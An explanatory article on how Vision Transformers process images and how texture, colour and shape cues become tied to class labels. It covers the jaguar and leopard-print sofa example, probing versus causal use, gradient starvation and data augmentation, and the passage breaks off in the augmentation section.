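# Visual biases in Vision Transformers: how texture, colour and shape become tied to a class

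## How does a Vision Transformer turn an image into a class label?

A Vision Transformer (ViT) is a neural network that labels images. It cuts an image into small square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and passes information between the lists until one contains enough to pick a label. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues took the design almost unchanged from the Transformer networks that process text (*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, 2020). They showed that with enough training data, a ViT could match or beat the convolutional networks (CNNs) that dominated image recognition at the time.

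To label pictures well, a ViT has to learn which visible properties, or cues, go with which label. The cues researchers have studied most are texture, colour and shape. A classifier has a visual bias if its output depends systematically on a cue, which may make its labels more or less accurate. For example, a jaguar's ringed spots, or rosettes, help to distinguish it from other big cats, but a network that relied on spots alone might also label a piece of spotted fabric "jaguar".

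### One photograph, step by step

Suppose we give a colour photograph of a jaguar, 224 pixels wide and 224 high, to ViT-B/16, a common Vision Transformer. The "B" stands for Base, the model's size (12 layers and about 86 million adjustable numbers). The network divides the photograph into a grid of 14 by 14 patches, 196 in all. Each patch is 16 pixels on a side, hence the "16" in the name. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, so a patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 values. Together, the patches hold all 196 × 768 = 150,528 values in the original photograph.

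The model then multiplies the 768 values of each patch by a learned matrix, E, which is the same for all 196 patches. The result is a vector called the patch embedding, which also has 768 entries. The two sizes match by coincidence. With patches of 32 pixels a side, each patch would hold 3,072 values, but the embedding would still have 768 entries. Each entry of an embedding is a weighted sum of the pixel values in the patch, so one entry might measure how orange the patch is and another how sharply it darkens from left to right.

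A patch embedding does not record where in the image the patch was, so the network adds a position embedding, a learned vector that differs for each place in the grid. Before training, these vectors contain no information about rows, columns or neighbours. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues inspected a larger trained model, they found that nearby patches had similar position embeddings and that the model had learned the row and column structure during training.

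One more vector joins the sequence at the front. This class token corresponds to no patch and starts out the same for every image; its job is to end up holding a summary from which the network can read off the label. With c for the class token, x₁ to x₁₉₆ for the patches and P for the position embeddings, the starting state is

z₀ = [c; x₁E; x₂E; …; x₁₉₆E] + P

which makes 197 vectors of 768 numbers. Twelve blocks process them in turn, and each block performs two operations:

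z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

LN is layer normalisation, which brings each vector to a standard scale. Attention moves information between positions. Learned matrices turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. The network takes the dot product of one position's query with the key of every position and divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in a key. A softmax then turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the position receives the weighted sum of all the values. Every block of ViT-B/16 runs twelve of these operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head uses queries and keys of 64 numbers and computes its own table of 197 by 197 weights.

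In this way, a patch showing half a rosette in the jaguar photograph can take in information from the next patch along the flank, from an ear, or from leaves at the edge of the frame, however far away they are. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far the attention heads reach. They found that some heads in the lowest layers already attended to most of the image, while others attended to nearby patches. The average distance increased with depth.

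The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes the vector at each of the 197 positions separately. It expands the vector from 768 to 3,072 numbers, applies a non-linear function and compresses the result back to 768. The non-linearity lets the MLP respond to a combination of properties, such as a dark ring and tawny ground together, whereas a weighted sum could only add them up.

Both formulas include the old vector on the right-hand side, so each block adds to the vector rather than overwriting it. After the last block, the state of any position equals its starting embedding plus 24 additions, two from each block. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes it as a "communication channel" that every module reads from and writes to. Its contents broadly shift from colours and lines in earlier blocks to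 objects in later ones.

After block twelve the classifier sets aside the 196 patch vectors and keeps only the class token, normalised once more; call it y. The last layer has one weight vector w and one constant b for each class, and computes a score, the logit:

logit(jaguar) = w(jaguar) · y + b(jaguar)

A final softmax turns the logits of all classes into probabilities, whose ratios depend only on the differences between logits. If the jaguar's logit exceeds the leopard's by 2, the jaguar gets about 7.4 times the leopard's probability (e² ≈ 7.4), whatever the other classes' logits are. A cue that raises both logits equally, as a cat's face might, doesn't help the network distinguish the two animals. The probabilities of the network's classes always sum to one, even when the image shows none of those classes.

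The class token seems to gather most of its information from the patches late in the network. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, cut it off from the patches in the first eleven layers of a ViT-B/16 and inserted the same vector for every image at the twelfth. The model still classified 78.61% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, against 84.20% for the intact network. They also applied the final classifier, without retraining it, to single patch vectors from the last layer, and it was right 75.75% of the time on average. By the last layer, then, nearly every position holds much the same summary of the whole image, though before that layer the patch vectors mostly represent their own part of the picture.

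A CNN, by contrast, slides small filters over the picture. Each filter computes its response from a few neighbouring pixels, with the same weights at every position. Later layers combine neighbouring responses, so the area that can influence a single unit widens only gradually. Every layer is therefore built to work on local, two-dimensional neighbourhoods and to produce a shifted response when a pattern shifts. A ViT has much less of this structure built in, and apart from the division into patches, it has to learn spatial relations from data. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) also note in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* that a trained filter stays the same whatever the image contains, while attention weights depend on the content of the patches and so change from one photograph to the next.

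### Texture, colour and shape

Everyday words for how things look are too vague for experiments, so researchers define them by what remains in an image after they damage it in a particular way.

Texture is a local pattern that stays recognisable when pieces of the surface are rearranged. A photograph of a jaguar's flank still looks like jaguar fur after being cut into tiles and shuffled. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, define a texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout. Whether something counts as a texture depends on scale. They treat a single bottle as an object with a shape, but a picture filled with bottles as a texture. By the same reasoning, one rosette is a small shape and a coat of rosettes is a texture.

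Shape is the outline of an object together with the spatial arrangement of its parts. Shuffling destroys it. Filling in the object with black on a white background preserves only the outline. Geirhos and colleagues therefore distinguish this silhouette from object shape in a fuller sense, which includes the contours inside the outline. An edge drawing keeps more of those inner contours.

Colour is the easiest to isolate, because converting the photograph to greyscale removes it and leaves both the rosettes and the outline of the cat. Blurring blends the rosettes into the tawny coat but keeps the overall colours and the rough form of the body. A bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges, keeps the form better than a plain blur.

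None of these operations affects only the feature it targets. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measured how much texture and shape each one preserves. On 800 ImageNet photographs, they computed two indices of texture (local variance and the amount of fine detail) and two of shape (how well edges and brightness gradients match the original), then averaged each pair. The unaltered image scores 1 on both averages.

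| Operation | Texture that remains | Shape that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the tiles of a 6 × 6 grid | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Rotate each tile in place | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |

The perfect texture scores are less impressive than they look, because moving a tile leaves its interior unchanged almost by definition. The filters leave a third to a half of the texture in place and also damage the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial seams between tiles, so a network may fail because of the seams rather than the missing shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that the cues overlap, so no operation could separate them fully. They also vary the tile size. A 3 × 3 grid, with tiles about 75 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image, breaks up the whole body but leaves a head or a paw largely intact. A 6 × 6 grid, with tiles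 about 37 pixels wide, breaks up the parts too.

These definitions matter for a ViT because the cues enter the network at different points. Every pixel carries colour, so a weighted sum of the pixels in a patch is enough to extract it. A single patch can also contain fine texture, if the pattern is visible within 16 pixels. Several rosettes may fit into one patch when a jaguar is distant, but in a close-up a single rosette may stretch over four or more patches, and the network then has to combine information across patches even to detect texture. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes an early feature that responds to an L-shaped corner when the corner fits the patch grid, but fails when the same corner falls across several patches.

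Apart from such small contours, shape exists only in the relations between patches. No single patch shows that the head joins the body at one end and the tail at the other. To use these relations, the network needs attention to combine information from the patches and position embeddings to track where each patch was. Without position embeddings, shuffling whole patches would not change the class token's output, because attention treats its input as an unordered collection. Naseer and colleagues trained a model without position embeddings and found that it still classified reasonably well. They also tested DeiT, a family of ViTs designed to train on less data, on shuffled images. Accuracy was highest when the shuffled tiles coincided with the model's own patches, so that shuffling changed the patches' positions but left their content intact.

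So the contents of small regions, in any order, carry much of the information needed to assign a label. Experiments with BagNets also support this. BagNets are CNNs that combine evidence from many small windows and have no access to long-range spatial relations. Geirhos and colleagues report that a BagNet with windows of 17 by 17 pixels, about the size of a ViT patch, had the correct ImageNet class among its five best guesses for 80.3% of images, compared with 92.9% for an unrestricted network of the same family. This measures how well a network can classify images from local information, not which cue a ViT prefers when all cues are available.

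### ImageNet and its spotted cats

The labels in most of these experiments come from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its standard version has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million images, and a larger version, ImageNet-21k, has about 21,000 classes and 14 million images. ImageNet's official list names each class with a group of synonyms, such as "jaguar, panther, Panthera onca, Felis onca" for the jaguar. Three other spotted cats, the leopard, snow leopard and cheetah, have their own classes.

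The class names hardly matter for training, because software replaces each class with a number based on the sorted order of the class codes, as Hugging Face's *imagenet 1k* documents. These numbers don't indicate that a jaguar resembles a leopard more than it resembles a cello, so the network has to learn what separates or groups the four cats from the pixels.

Big cats are easy for a classifier to confuse. In results from the University of Tokyo, for a classifier that may not be a ViT, the top five guesses for a jaguar photograph were snow leopard first, leopard second and jaguar third, followed by tiger and cheetah. University of Tokyo results also show the opposite error for a leopard photograph, with jaguar first and leopard second. Two photographs can't show how often this happens, but they do show which classes' logits the jaguar logit has to exceed.

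### Three ways to train a ViT

Every plain ViT of this size runs the forward pass described above, up to the step that produces the label. The weights depend on how the model was trained, and three training schemes recur in research on visual cues.

A supervised ViT learns from labelled photographs. For each image, it computes a probability for each possible label, and training adjusts the weights to make the correct label more probable. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs trained only on standard ImageNet were a few percentage points less accurate than CNNs of similar size, and overtook them only when trained on larger datasets. Many supervised ViTs therefore train on a larger dataset first, then on standard ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

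CLIP learns from captions. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They trained an image network (in some versions a ViT) together with a text network, so that matching images and texts receive similar vectors and mismatched ones receive dissimilar vectors. Each training step compared 32,768 images with as many texts. CLIP can classify a photograph without a layer trained on ImageNet. The text network converts the class names into vectors, and CLIP picks the class whose vector is closest to the image's. The wording of the class names therefore matters. ImageNet lists "panther" as a synonym for both the jaguar and the cougar, which has no spots. This is harmless to a network that learns from class numbers, but it could cause one that works from names to confuse the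 two.

DINO trains without labels or captions. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes the method as self-distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the output of a teacher network. The two networks receive differently altered versions of the same image, and the teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's (*DinoTwins*, 2025). The training loss is −Σ p(teacher) log p(student), summed over the entries of the output, and it is small when the student gives high probability to the same entries as the teacher. Because these entries don't correspond to named classes, researchers obtain a class label by training a linear layer on top of the finished network with labelled images. Caron and colleagues reached 80.1% accuracy on ImageNet this way with a ViT-Base. DINO may well develop a feature for rosettes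 during its training, but the link from that feature to the label "jaguar" forms only in the added layer.

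## What counts as a visual bias?

A photograph of a leopard-print sofa is a simple test of whether a classifier recognises a spotted cat or only its coat. In *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…*, Khurshudov (2015) gave one to CaffeNet, a CNN trained on ImageNet, and it classified the sofa as a jaguar (class 290).

The meaning of that number depends on how the classes are ordered. In Hugging Face's *imagenet 1k id2label* list, 288 is the leopard, 289 the snow leopard, 290 the jaguar and 293 the cheetah. The University of Tokyo results use another numbering, in which 445 is the jaguar and 290 is a horseshoe crab. According to the example notebook for Caffe, the software CaffeNet runs on, the model follows the order of ImageNet's class codes, and its output for a tabby cat is 281. The tabby is also 281 in Hugging Face's list, so CaffeNet did label the sofa "jaguar". Class 831, "studio couch,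 day bed", would have been a much better label.

This test used one picture and one network, which was not a ViT. The network was also a weak classifier by later standards. OpenVINO, a toolkit for running trained networks, lists CaffeNet's top prediction as correct for 56.7% of ordinary pictures. The set-up also favoured texture. Khurshudov's code resized the photograph to 500 by 500 pixels, but CaffeNet accepts only 227 by 227. By default, Caffe averages ten predictions, made from the centre and corners of the picture and their mirror images. Each view therefore covered about a fifth of the photograph, and a sofa that filled the frame would not have appeared whole in any of them. The code printed only the winning class, so the margin by which "jaguar" won is unknown.

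Khurshudov also tried several commercial services and reported that none recognised a rotated version of the sofa. Two commenters in the Hacker News discussion, *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears* (2015), reported that one of these services, Wolfram's ImageIdentify, recognised the sofa when it was upright. No one seems to have published a repeat of the test on a ViT.

Even for CaffeNet, one comparison is missing: the same sofa in a plain cover. Without it, the spots are only the obvious suspect.

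### Five meanings of one word

Machine learning researchers use "bias" for many things and don't always define it, as *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) points out. Five of these meanings matter for visual cues, and a finding about one may not hold for the others.

An inductive bias is whatever leads a learning method to favour one general rule over another when both fit the training examples. This is roughly Mitchell's 1980 definition, which *Comparative Experiments on Disambiguating Word Senses* quotes. The small sliding filters of a CNN are an inductive bias because they make rules about local patterns easy to learn. A ViT has less of this bias built in. In both networks, the inductive bias is present before training starts, when the network has not yet linked rosettes to jaguars.

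Researchers can test the trained network on pictures whose cues point to different classes and count how often it follows each cue. The sofa is a rough example of such a picture, with the outline of a couch and the surface of a cat. The shape-bias score expresses the network's preference as a single number.

Reliance is how much performance falls when a cue is removed from ordinary pictures. It can differ from preference. Burgert and colleagues argue that a network may favour a cue in a conflict because it is conspicuous, even if it is not the most useful one for prediction. A network may also depend heavily on one cue in ordinary photographs but follow another when the two conflict.

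A learned association links one cue to one class. *Explorations in Texture Learning* (2024) maps these links by giving an ImageNet-trained CNN pictures that contain only a texture and recording which object classes it predicts. *Visual Explanation by Interpretation* (2017) identifies features in a CNN for the fur patterns of the jaguar, leopard and tiger. A network may associate rosettes with "jaguar" and still rely on shape for most other classes.

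A spurious correlation is a property of the data. If most jaguar photographs show green foliage, foliage predicts the label without being part of what "jaguar" means. A network trained on those photographs may or may not depend on the foliage. *Visual Explanation by Interpretation* found features for background colours among its cat classes, which suggests that its CNN had learned some such correlations.

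These visual biases are distinct from social bias, which *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023) defines as disproportionate weight for or against a person or group, usually in a way that people consider unfair. The survey ties unfairness to protected attributes such as gender, race and age. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) explicitly exclude biases with a societal impact from their study of shape and texture, *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*

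Visual and social biases can overlap when the pictures show people. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that unrepresentative data may create spurious correlations between sensitive characteristics and those relevant to the task. On a dataset of fashion photographs, the CNN features in *Visual Explanation by Interpretation* included hair length and clothing colour. If a model used such a feature as a proxy for gender, its visual bias could also be a social bias.

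### Change one cue, hold the rest fixed

A working definition can start from the comparison that the sofa test lacked. Take a photograph x and make a copy, x′, in which one cue is different and everything else is the same. For a class c, calculate

Δ(c) = logit(c, x) − logit(c, x′)

If Δ(c) is clearly positive across many photographs, the original cue raises the score of class c, and the network has a visual bias that links the two. If Δ(c) is clearly negative, the cue lowers the score. One photograph isn't enough to show a bias, because a bias is a systematic dependence and a single result may be a fluke.

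*Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) uses a similar criterion. If researchers can vary the texture in a picture without changing the classification, texture probably isn't the main basis for it. Measuring logits makes the criterion more sensitive, because the jaguar's score may fall a long way and still be the highest, leaving the classification unchanged.

The choice between two classes depends only on the difference between their logits, so Δ(jaguar) − Δ(leopard) measures how much a cue separates jaguars from leopards.

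For the same reason, a cue may matter when a class is compared with some alternatives but not others. *Rethinking the Image Feature Biases Exhibited by Deep CNN Models* (2021) describes two tasks based on this idea. In one, a CNN has to distinguish pigs from cats, dogs and lions, which are all hairy. In the other, it has to distinguish them from hippopotamuses, walruses and sea lions, and only the pig has a hairy coat. The researchers then weaken the pig's texture in both tasks and compare the results. They expect local texture to identify the pig easily only in the second task.

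Khurshudov describes the jaguar's rosettes as large, with a small black spot inside, and the leopard's as much smaller. A good edit to a jaguar photograph would shrink the rosettes and paint out the inner spots but leave the cat's outline, the background and most of the colours alone. If the jaguar logit then fell relative to the leopard logit consistently across many photographs, the rosettes would be biasing the network towards "jaguar", and that bias would help it tell the two cats apart.

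To test whether a sofa's spotted print leads a model to classify it as a jaguar, the same sofa should also be shown in a plain cover, ideally in the print's average colour. If the print raises the jaguar logit relative to the "studio couch" logit, the spots have contributed to the mistake. If the model also classifies the plain sofa as a jaguar, something other than the spots is causing that error. Establishing a bias rather than one odd result would require repeating the comparison with many sofas and several prints.

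### Why the rest won't stay fixed

Repainting an animal's coat nearly always changes more than one visual property. A jaguar's rosettes are dark rings on a tawny background, so removing them also makes the coat lighter on average and lowers its contrast. It also removes contours inside the animal's outline, which are part of its shape if shape means more than the outline. Any of these changes could cause a drop in the jaguar logit.

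Computer graphics offer the tightest control because the same solid can be rendered with any surface. *From Images to 3D Shape Attributes* (2016) tested a CNN that predicted properties of shape, such as whether a surface was made of flat planes. The researchers rendered a series of solids in six materials, including wood, random dots and leopard print. Changing the material shifted the network's predictions, though the actual shape still controlled them. Even here, "texture" was not a single cue, since the network responded differently to two materials that had the same random pattern but different distributions of brightness, which made one of them look like marble.

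Photographs are harder to control. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) uses image-generating models to put a new surface on an object, such as slime on a golden retriever, while "largely preserving" its shape. It then blends the original picture into the altered one in 20 equal steps. This shows how much of the change is needed to alter a response, but each blend also includes part of any other change the generator made, such as a slightly different ear.

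Researchers can compare unedited photographs of the same class that happen to contain different textures, as *Err on the Side of Texture* does. However, these photographs may also differ in pose, distance and lighting. For example, a jaguar's texture may look unusual because the animal is wet or half hidden.

Very occasionally, an animal naturally lacks its usual pattern, so the image needs no editing. *AI vs a giraffe with no spots* (AI Weirdness, 2023) reports how models that answer questions about pictures handled a giraffe with a plain coat. One described the animal as spotted, with a brown and white pattern. This is the reverse of the sofa example, because the pattern was missing but the rest of the giraffe was enough to produce the word "spotted". It is weak evidence about ViT classifiers, though, since the word may have come from the language part of the model, which associates giraffes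 with spots.

### Encoded is not the same as used

Researchers can test whether a network encodes a cue by training a probe, a separate small model that predicts some property of the image from the network's activations. Training the probe doesn't change the network's weights.

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested probes on pictures that kept their outlines but were filled with random textures or colours. Probes trained only on natural pictures still reached 96.7% accuracy on the activations of DINOv3-L, a large relative of DINO, and 96.6% on those of a large CLIP model. The activations therefore contain information about which regions are figure and which are background, even without natural surfaces. The probes don't measure how much a class label would depend on that information.

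Probes can find information that nobody trained the network to provide. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) found that a linear probe with 769 parameters could estimate how far away things were from the internal activations of a ViT trained only to classify. The probe was most accurate at layer 8, and probes with 257 times as many parameters did no better. But the paper treats such results as correlational, because Hewitt and Liang had shown that a probe can recover information the model does not use.

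The last layer of a ViT shows how this can happen. The jaguar logit is w(jaguar) · y + b(jaguar), where y is the final class-token vector. Suppose that making the background greener changes y by αu, where u is a fixed direction of length one and α grows with the amount of green. A probe can read the colour by measuring how far y extends along u. The jaguar logit, meanwhile, changes by

α × (w(jaguar) · u)

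If w(jaguar) is at right angles to u, Δ(jaguar) is zero, however large α becomes. The green is still encoded, and a probe will find it, but the network has no bias linking green to "jaguar". For green not to affect the choice between jaguar and leopard, a weaker condition is enough, that w(jaguar) · u equals w(leopard) · u.

A colour that no class uses is less plausible. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and y has only 768 entries, so there is probably no direction that leaves every comparison between classes unchanged. In practice, "ignored" means the effect is too small to matter for the classes in question.

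Accuracy alone can't establish this. Burgert and colleagues tested a ViT on 16 broad categories, and it kept 97.7% of its original accuracy when they converted the pictures to greyscale. On average it apparently needed colour very little, but its logits may have shifted without changing the answer, and a small average loss can hide a large loss for a few classes.

Later blocks may use, transform or drop a cue that is present before the last layer, so researchers have to intervene on the activations to find out which happens. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) did this with ViTs trained to count objects. In the final layer, probes could decode the count from patches that contained objects, but replacing the activations at those patches had no effect on the network's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, even though probes could barely decode the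 count there.

This is largely because of how information reaches the class token. Patches in the middle layers can still pass information to it through attention. By the end, the class token already contains the information needed for classification, and the classifier doesn't use the patch vectors. Whether a probe detects a cue is therefore weak evidence of whether the cue matters.

*Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (2023) examines what the classifier uses more directly, by comparing intermediate vectors with the network's own class vectors instead of training a new probe. It also reports that linear probes do not necessarily find the features relevant to classification.

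Larger systems have the same gap. Gavrikov and colleagues studied models that pass a vision network's output to a language model. That output contained both shape and texture cues, but the language model tended to suppress one of them, so the final answer was based on the other.

### Bias without a verdict

"Bias" is used here in a technical sense, to describe what a classifier's output depends on, and does not imply criticism as it does in ordinary speech. Every classifier that responds to differences between pictures has visual biases in this sense, so one with none would give every picture the same scores.

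Inductive biases are just as necessary. Countless rules fit any set of jaguar photographs, including one that applies the label only to those photographs. *Why we need biased AI* (2022) explains that an algorithm without prior assumptions would have no basis for choosing among these rules, so it could not generalise to new examples.

What matters is whether the leaning suits the case. *How to Shift Bias* works this out for a learner that makes yes-or-no guesses. The learner leans towards one answer with strength s, between 0 and 1, and has a small error rate p when it doesn't lean at all. The gap between its average guess and the truth is

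(1 − s)p if it leans the right way

(1 − s)p + s if it leans the wrong way

With p = 0.05 and s = 0.8, the gap is 0.01 in the first case and 0.81 in the second, so a strong leaning can nearly eliminate the error or make it much larger, depending on the case.

The formula is about learning methods, but a learned association behaves similarly. The same strong link from rosettes to "jaguar" produces the right label for the cat and the wrong one for the sofa. Gavrikov and colleagues assume that vision models have many cue biases, only a few of which are harmful or out of line with human perception. Their example of a benign one is the tendency to label a picture by its foreground. Few people would object to that in a wildlife photograph, but it would be a nuisance in a network meant to identify the landscape.

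## How does training tie a texture, colour or shape to a class?

Before training, nothing connects rosettes to the label "jaguar". The weight vector w(jaguar) in a ViT's last layer holds zeros or small random numbers, so rosettes affect the jaguar logit about as much as the cello logit. Training builds the connection through many small corrections, and one formula gives the size and direction of each correction.

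A supervised classifier learns by reducing its cross-entropy loss, L = −log p(t), where p(t) is the probability it gives to the correct class t. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Written in terms of the logits, it is

L = −logit(t) + log Σ exp(logit(k))

with the sum running over all classes k. The derivative with respect to the logit of any class c is

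∂L/∂logit(c) = p(c) − 1[c = t]

where 1[c = t] equals 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Since logit(c) = w(c) · y + b(c), and y is the final class-token vector, the gradient for the weights is

∂L/∂w(c) = (p(c) − 1[c = t]) y

Gradient descent moves the weights a small step, of size η, in the direction opposite to the gradient. If the network gives a jaguar photograph a 10% probability of "jaguar", the step adds 0.9ηy to w(jaguar). If it gives a leopard photograph a 30% probability of "jaguar", the step subtracts 0.3ηy from w(jaguar).

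Now suppose that one direction in y responds to rosettes, and let a be the strength of that response in a given photograph. Each jaguar photograph with rosettes increases the weight of this direction in w(jaguar), and each photograph of something else with rosettes decreases it. At the very start, when all 1,000 classes are equally probable and equally common, the total change from one pass through the data is approximately

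ηN × (average a in jaguar photographs − average a in all photographs)

where N is the number of jaguar photographs. A cue gains weight if it is more common in the class than in the rest of the data. Sharp focus, which most photographs have, gains almost nothing. The formula contains no term for whether the cue belongs to the animal, so green foliage gains weight on the same terms as fur.

The errors also change the rest of the network. The gradient for y is the sum of (p(c) − 1[c = t]) w(c) over all classes, and backpropagation carries it through the twelve blocks to adjust their attention and MLP weights. A ViT therefore learns its response to rosettes and the weight on that response at the same time. In CLIP, a caption's vector replaces w(jaguar), and the softmax is taken over the captions in a batch. In DINO, the formula with class labels applies only to the added linear layer.

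### Two cues in ten thousand pictures

A small invented dataset of 1,000 jaguar images and 9,000 others illustrates the effect of these corrections. Ringed spots appear in 950 of the jaguar images and 90 of the others, and a cat outline appears in 800 of the jaguar images and 1,800 of the others. We assume for now that the two cues are independent within each group, so a jaguar image with spots is just as likely to show an outline as one without.

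Evidence then adds up in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "jaguar" divided by the probability of "not jaguar". The starting point is ln(1,000/9,000) = −2.20. Spots are 95 times as common among jaguars (95% against 1%), which adds ln 95 = 4.55. A missing outline is a quarter as common among jaguars (20% against 80%), which adds ln 0.25 = −1.39. A spotted object without a cat outline therefore gets

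−2.20 + 4.55 − 1.39 = 0.97

which is a 73% probability of "jaguar". This is the sofa error in miniature, and nothing has gone wrong in the arithmetic. Given these counts and the independence assumption, 73% is the right answer.

Gradient descent arrives at the same numbers. If a classifier receives the two cues as ones and zeros, its loss is lowest when the log-odds are

−6.57 + 7.54 × spots + 2.77 × outline

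At that point the upward and downward corrections cancel out for every weight. The spots end up with nearly three times the weight of the outline because they are so rare outside the class.

Adding 400 spotted sofas to the other images brings the number with spots to 490 of 9,400 and lowers the contribution of spots from 4.55 to 2.90, even though the sofas have no cat outline and make up less than 4% of the enlarged dataset.

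| Ringed spots | Cat outline | P(jaguar), original data | P(jaguar), with 400 sofas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 98% | 89% |
| Yes | No | 73% | 32% |
| No | Yes | 2% | 2% |
| No | No | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The spotted sofas also lower the model's confidence on real jaguars, because the model assumes features are independent and so gives spots the same weight on a sofa as on a jaguar.

That assumption can give the wrong probability, because the totals do not show how many images have spots but no outline. If the 90 other spotted images are all leopards in full view, every spotted object without an outline in the original data is a jaguar, and the correct probability is 100%. If none of the 90 shows an outline, and every jaguar without spots also lacks an outline, the correct probability is 150 out of 240, or 62.5%. The assumption also counts the same evidence twice when cues occur together.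 Suppose a third cue, tawny fur with black marks, is present exactly when the ringed spots are. It adds no new information, but treating it as independent would add another 4.55 to the sum and raise the probability from 73% to 99.6%.

A trained network doesn't have to make this assumption. It fits all its weights together, so two cues that always appear together split the weight that one of them would have had alone. Its MLPs can also build a feature that combines spots and outline, which would let the network lower the sofa's score without lowering the cat's. But training favours that feature only if the training images include cases, such as the sofas, in which spots alone give the wrong answer.

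### How one cue slows the learning of another

The gradient formula multiplies every feature by the same error. When the network already classifies an image correctly with high confidence, p(t) is close to 1 and the error is close to zero, so no other feature in that image gains much weight.

Suppose a classifier trained on the invented dataset has so far learned only that a tenth of the images show jaguars. Summed over the original 10,000 images, the upward correction is 846 for the spots and 540 for the outline (in units of η). If the classifier then fits the spots perfectly before it learns anything about outlines, the correction for the outline drops to about 79. The outline is as informative as before, but fitting the spots has removed most of the error that would have increased the outline's weight.

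Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They considered a class in which every example contains one cue, a fraction λ also contains a second, and no example of the other class contains either. Either cue is enough to identify the class, but the second gains weight only from examples that also contain the first, where the first has already reduced the error. They proved that the second cue's contribution to the logit can never exceed λ times that of the first. For example, if a tenth of the class's examples contain the second cue and training stops once the network is 99.99% confident on the first cue alone, its confidence on the second cue alone is at most 72%.

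The proof covers a network with one hidden layer, favourable starting weights and classes that a straight boundary can separate, so it describes a tendency but does not predict what a ViT will do. Tachet des Combes and colleagues also tested the idea on photographs by brightening every dog picture, darkening every cat picture and training a standard deep network on them (the experiment predates the ViT). The network classified altered test pictures with 100% accuracy and unaltered ones with 43.2%, which is worse than chance. Whiskers, ears and body shapes were still in the training pictures, but the network had apparently learned little from them. The researchers attribute this to brightness being the most frequent cue, but it was also among the easiest to compute, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

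*Gradient Starvation* (2020) extends the theory. It treats a very wide network, whose output is approximately a linear function of its weights, and two features that training couples. If s₁ is the strength of the stronger feature in the data and z₂ is the network's final response to the weaker one, then

dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0

Strengthening the dominant feature thus weakens the response to the other, even after training has converged.

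The paper's best-known demonstration uses handwritten digits, which the network must sort into 0–4 and 5–9. The researchers coloured the digits red or green so that colour matched the label in 80 to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. They also made a quarter of the labels wrong, so shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the network reached 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. This drop is weaker evidence of starvation than it seems, because colour was the better cue in training. An ideal learner that had learned both cues would still have followed colour when the two disagreed.

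Two further results make a stronger case. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour, the network's confidence was almost total, although colour had been wrong in 10 to 20% of the training images. And when they added a penalty on large logits, test accuracy on the coloured digits rose to 68.4% with the same training images, so the shapes were learnable all along. (They used test images to choose the size of the penalty, which flatters that number.)

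The same work includes a test in which a CNN had to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up 1,387 of about 162,000 training images. Average accuracy was 94.61%, but for blond men it was 40.35%. Because the group was so small, the network could rely on gender as a cue for hair colour with very little increase in the total loss.

Starvation explains what happens to the slower cue but not which cue is slower. A related idea, simplicity bias, addresses that question by claiming that gradient descent finds simple rules before complicated ones. *Towards Holistic Vision in Deep Neural Networks* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to vision. Citing Shah and colleagues (2020), it argues that reliance on texture limits how well networks learn shape, which is more robust but more complex. The argument is plausible for a ViT because outlines span many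 patches. However, *Gradient Starvation* points out that ignoring weaker features can protect a network from overfitting, as long as the dominant feature still predicts the label in new images.

Texture is a simpler cue than shape in some images but not in others. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained two CNNs to label either the shape or the texture in images where the two conflicted. One set consisted of large letters made of small copies of another letter, so that "shape" and "texture" differed only in scale. Both CNNs learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and one of them, AlexNet, also learned it faster and from fewer examples. A BagNet with 17-by-17-pixel windows learned texture more easily. For ordinary CNNs, however, Hermann and colleagues concluded that the preference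 for texture comes from training on ImageNet, not from the network's design.

### Changing the pictures changes the bias

Most networks train on photographs that software has randomly cropped, recoloured or blurred. This practice, called data augmentation, changes how often each cue appears with its label. Hermann and colleagues measured the effect of augmentation on CNNs using the shape-bias score. They tested the networks on images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a knife with elephant skin. The score is the share of shape answers among all answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

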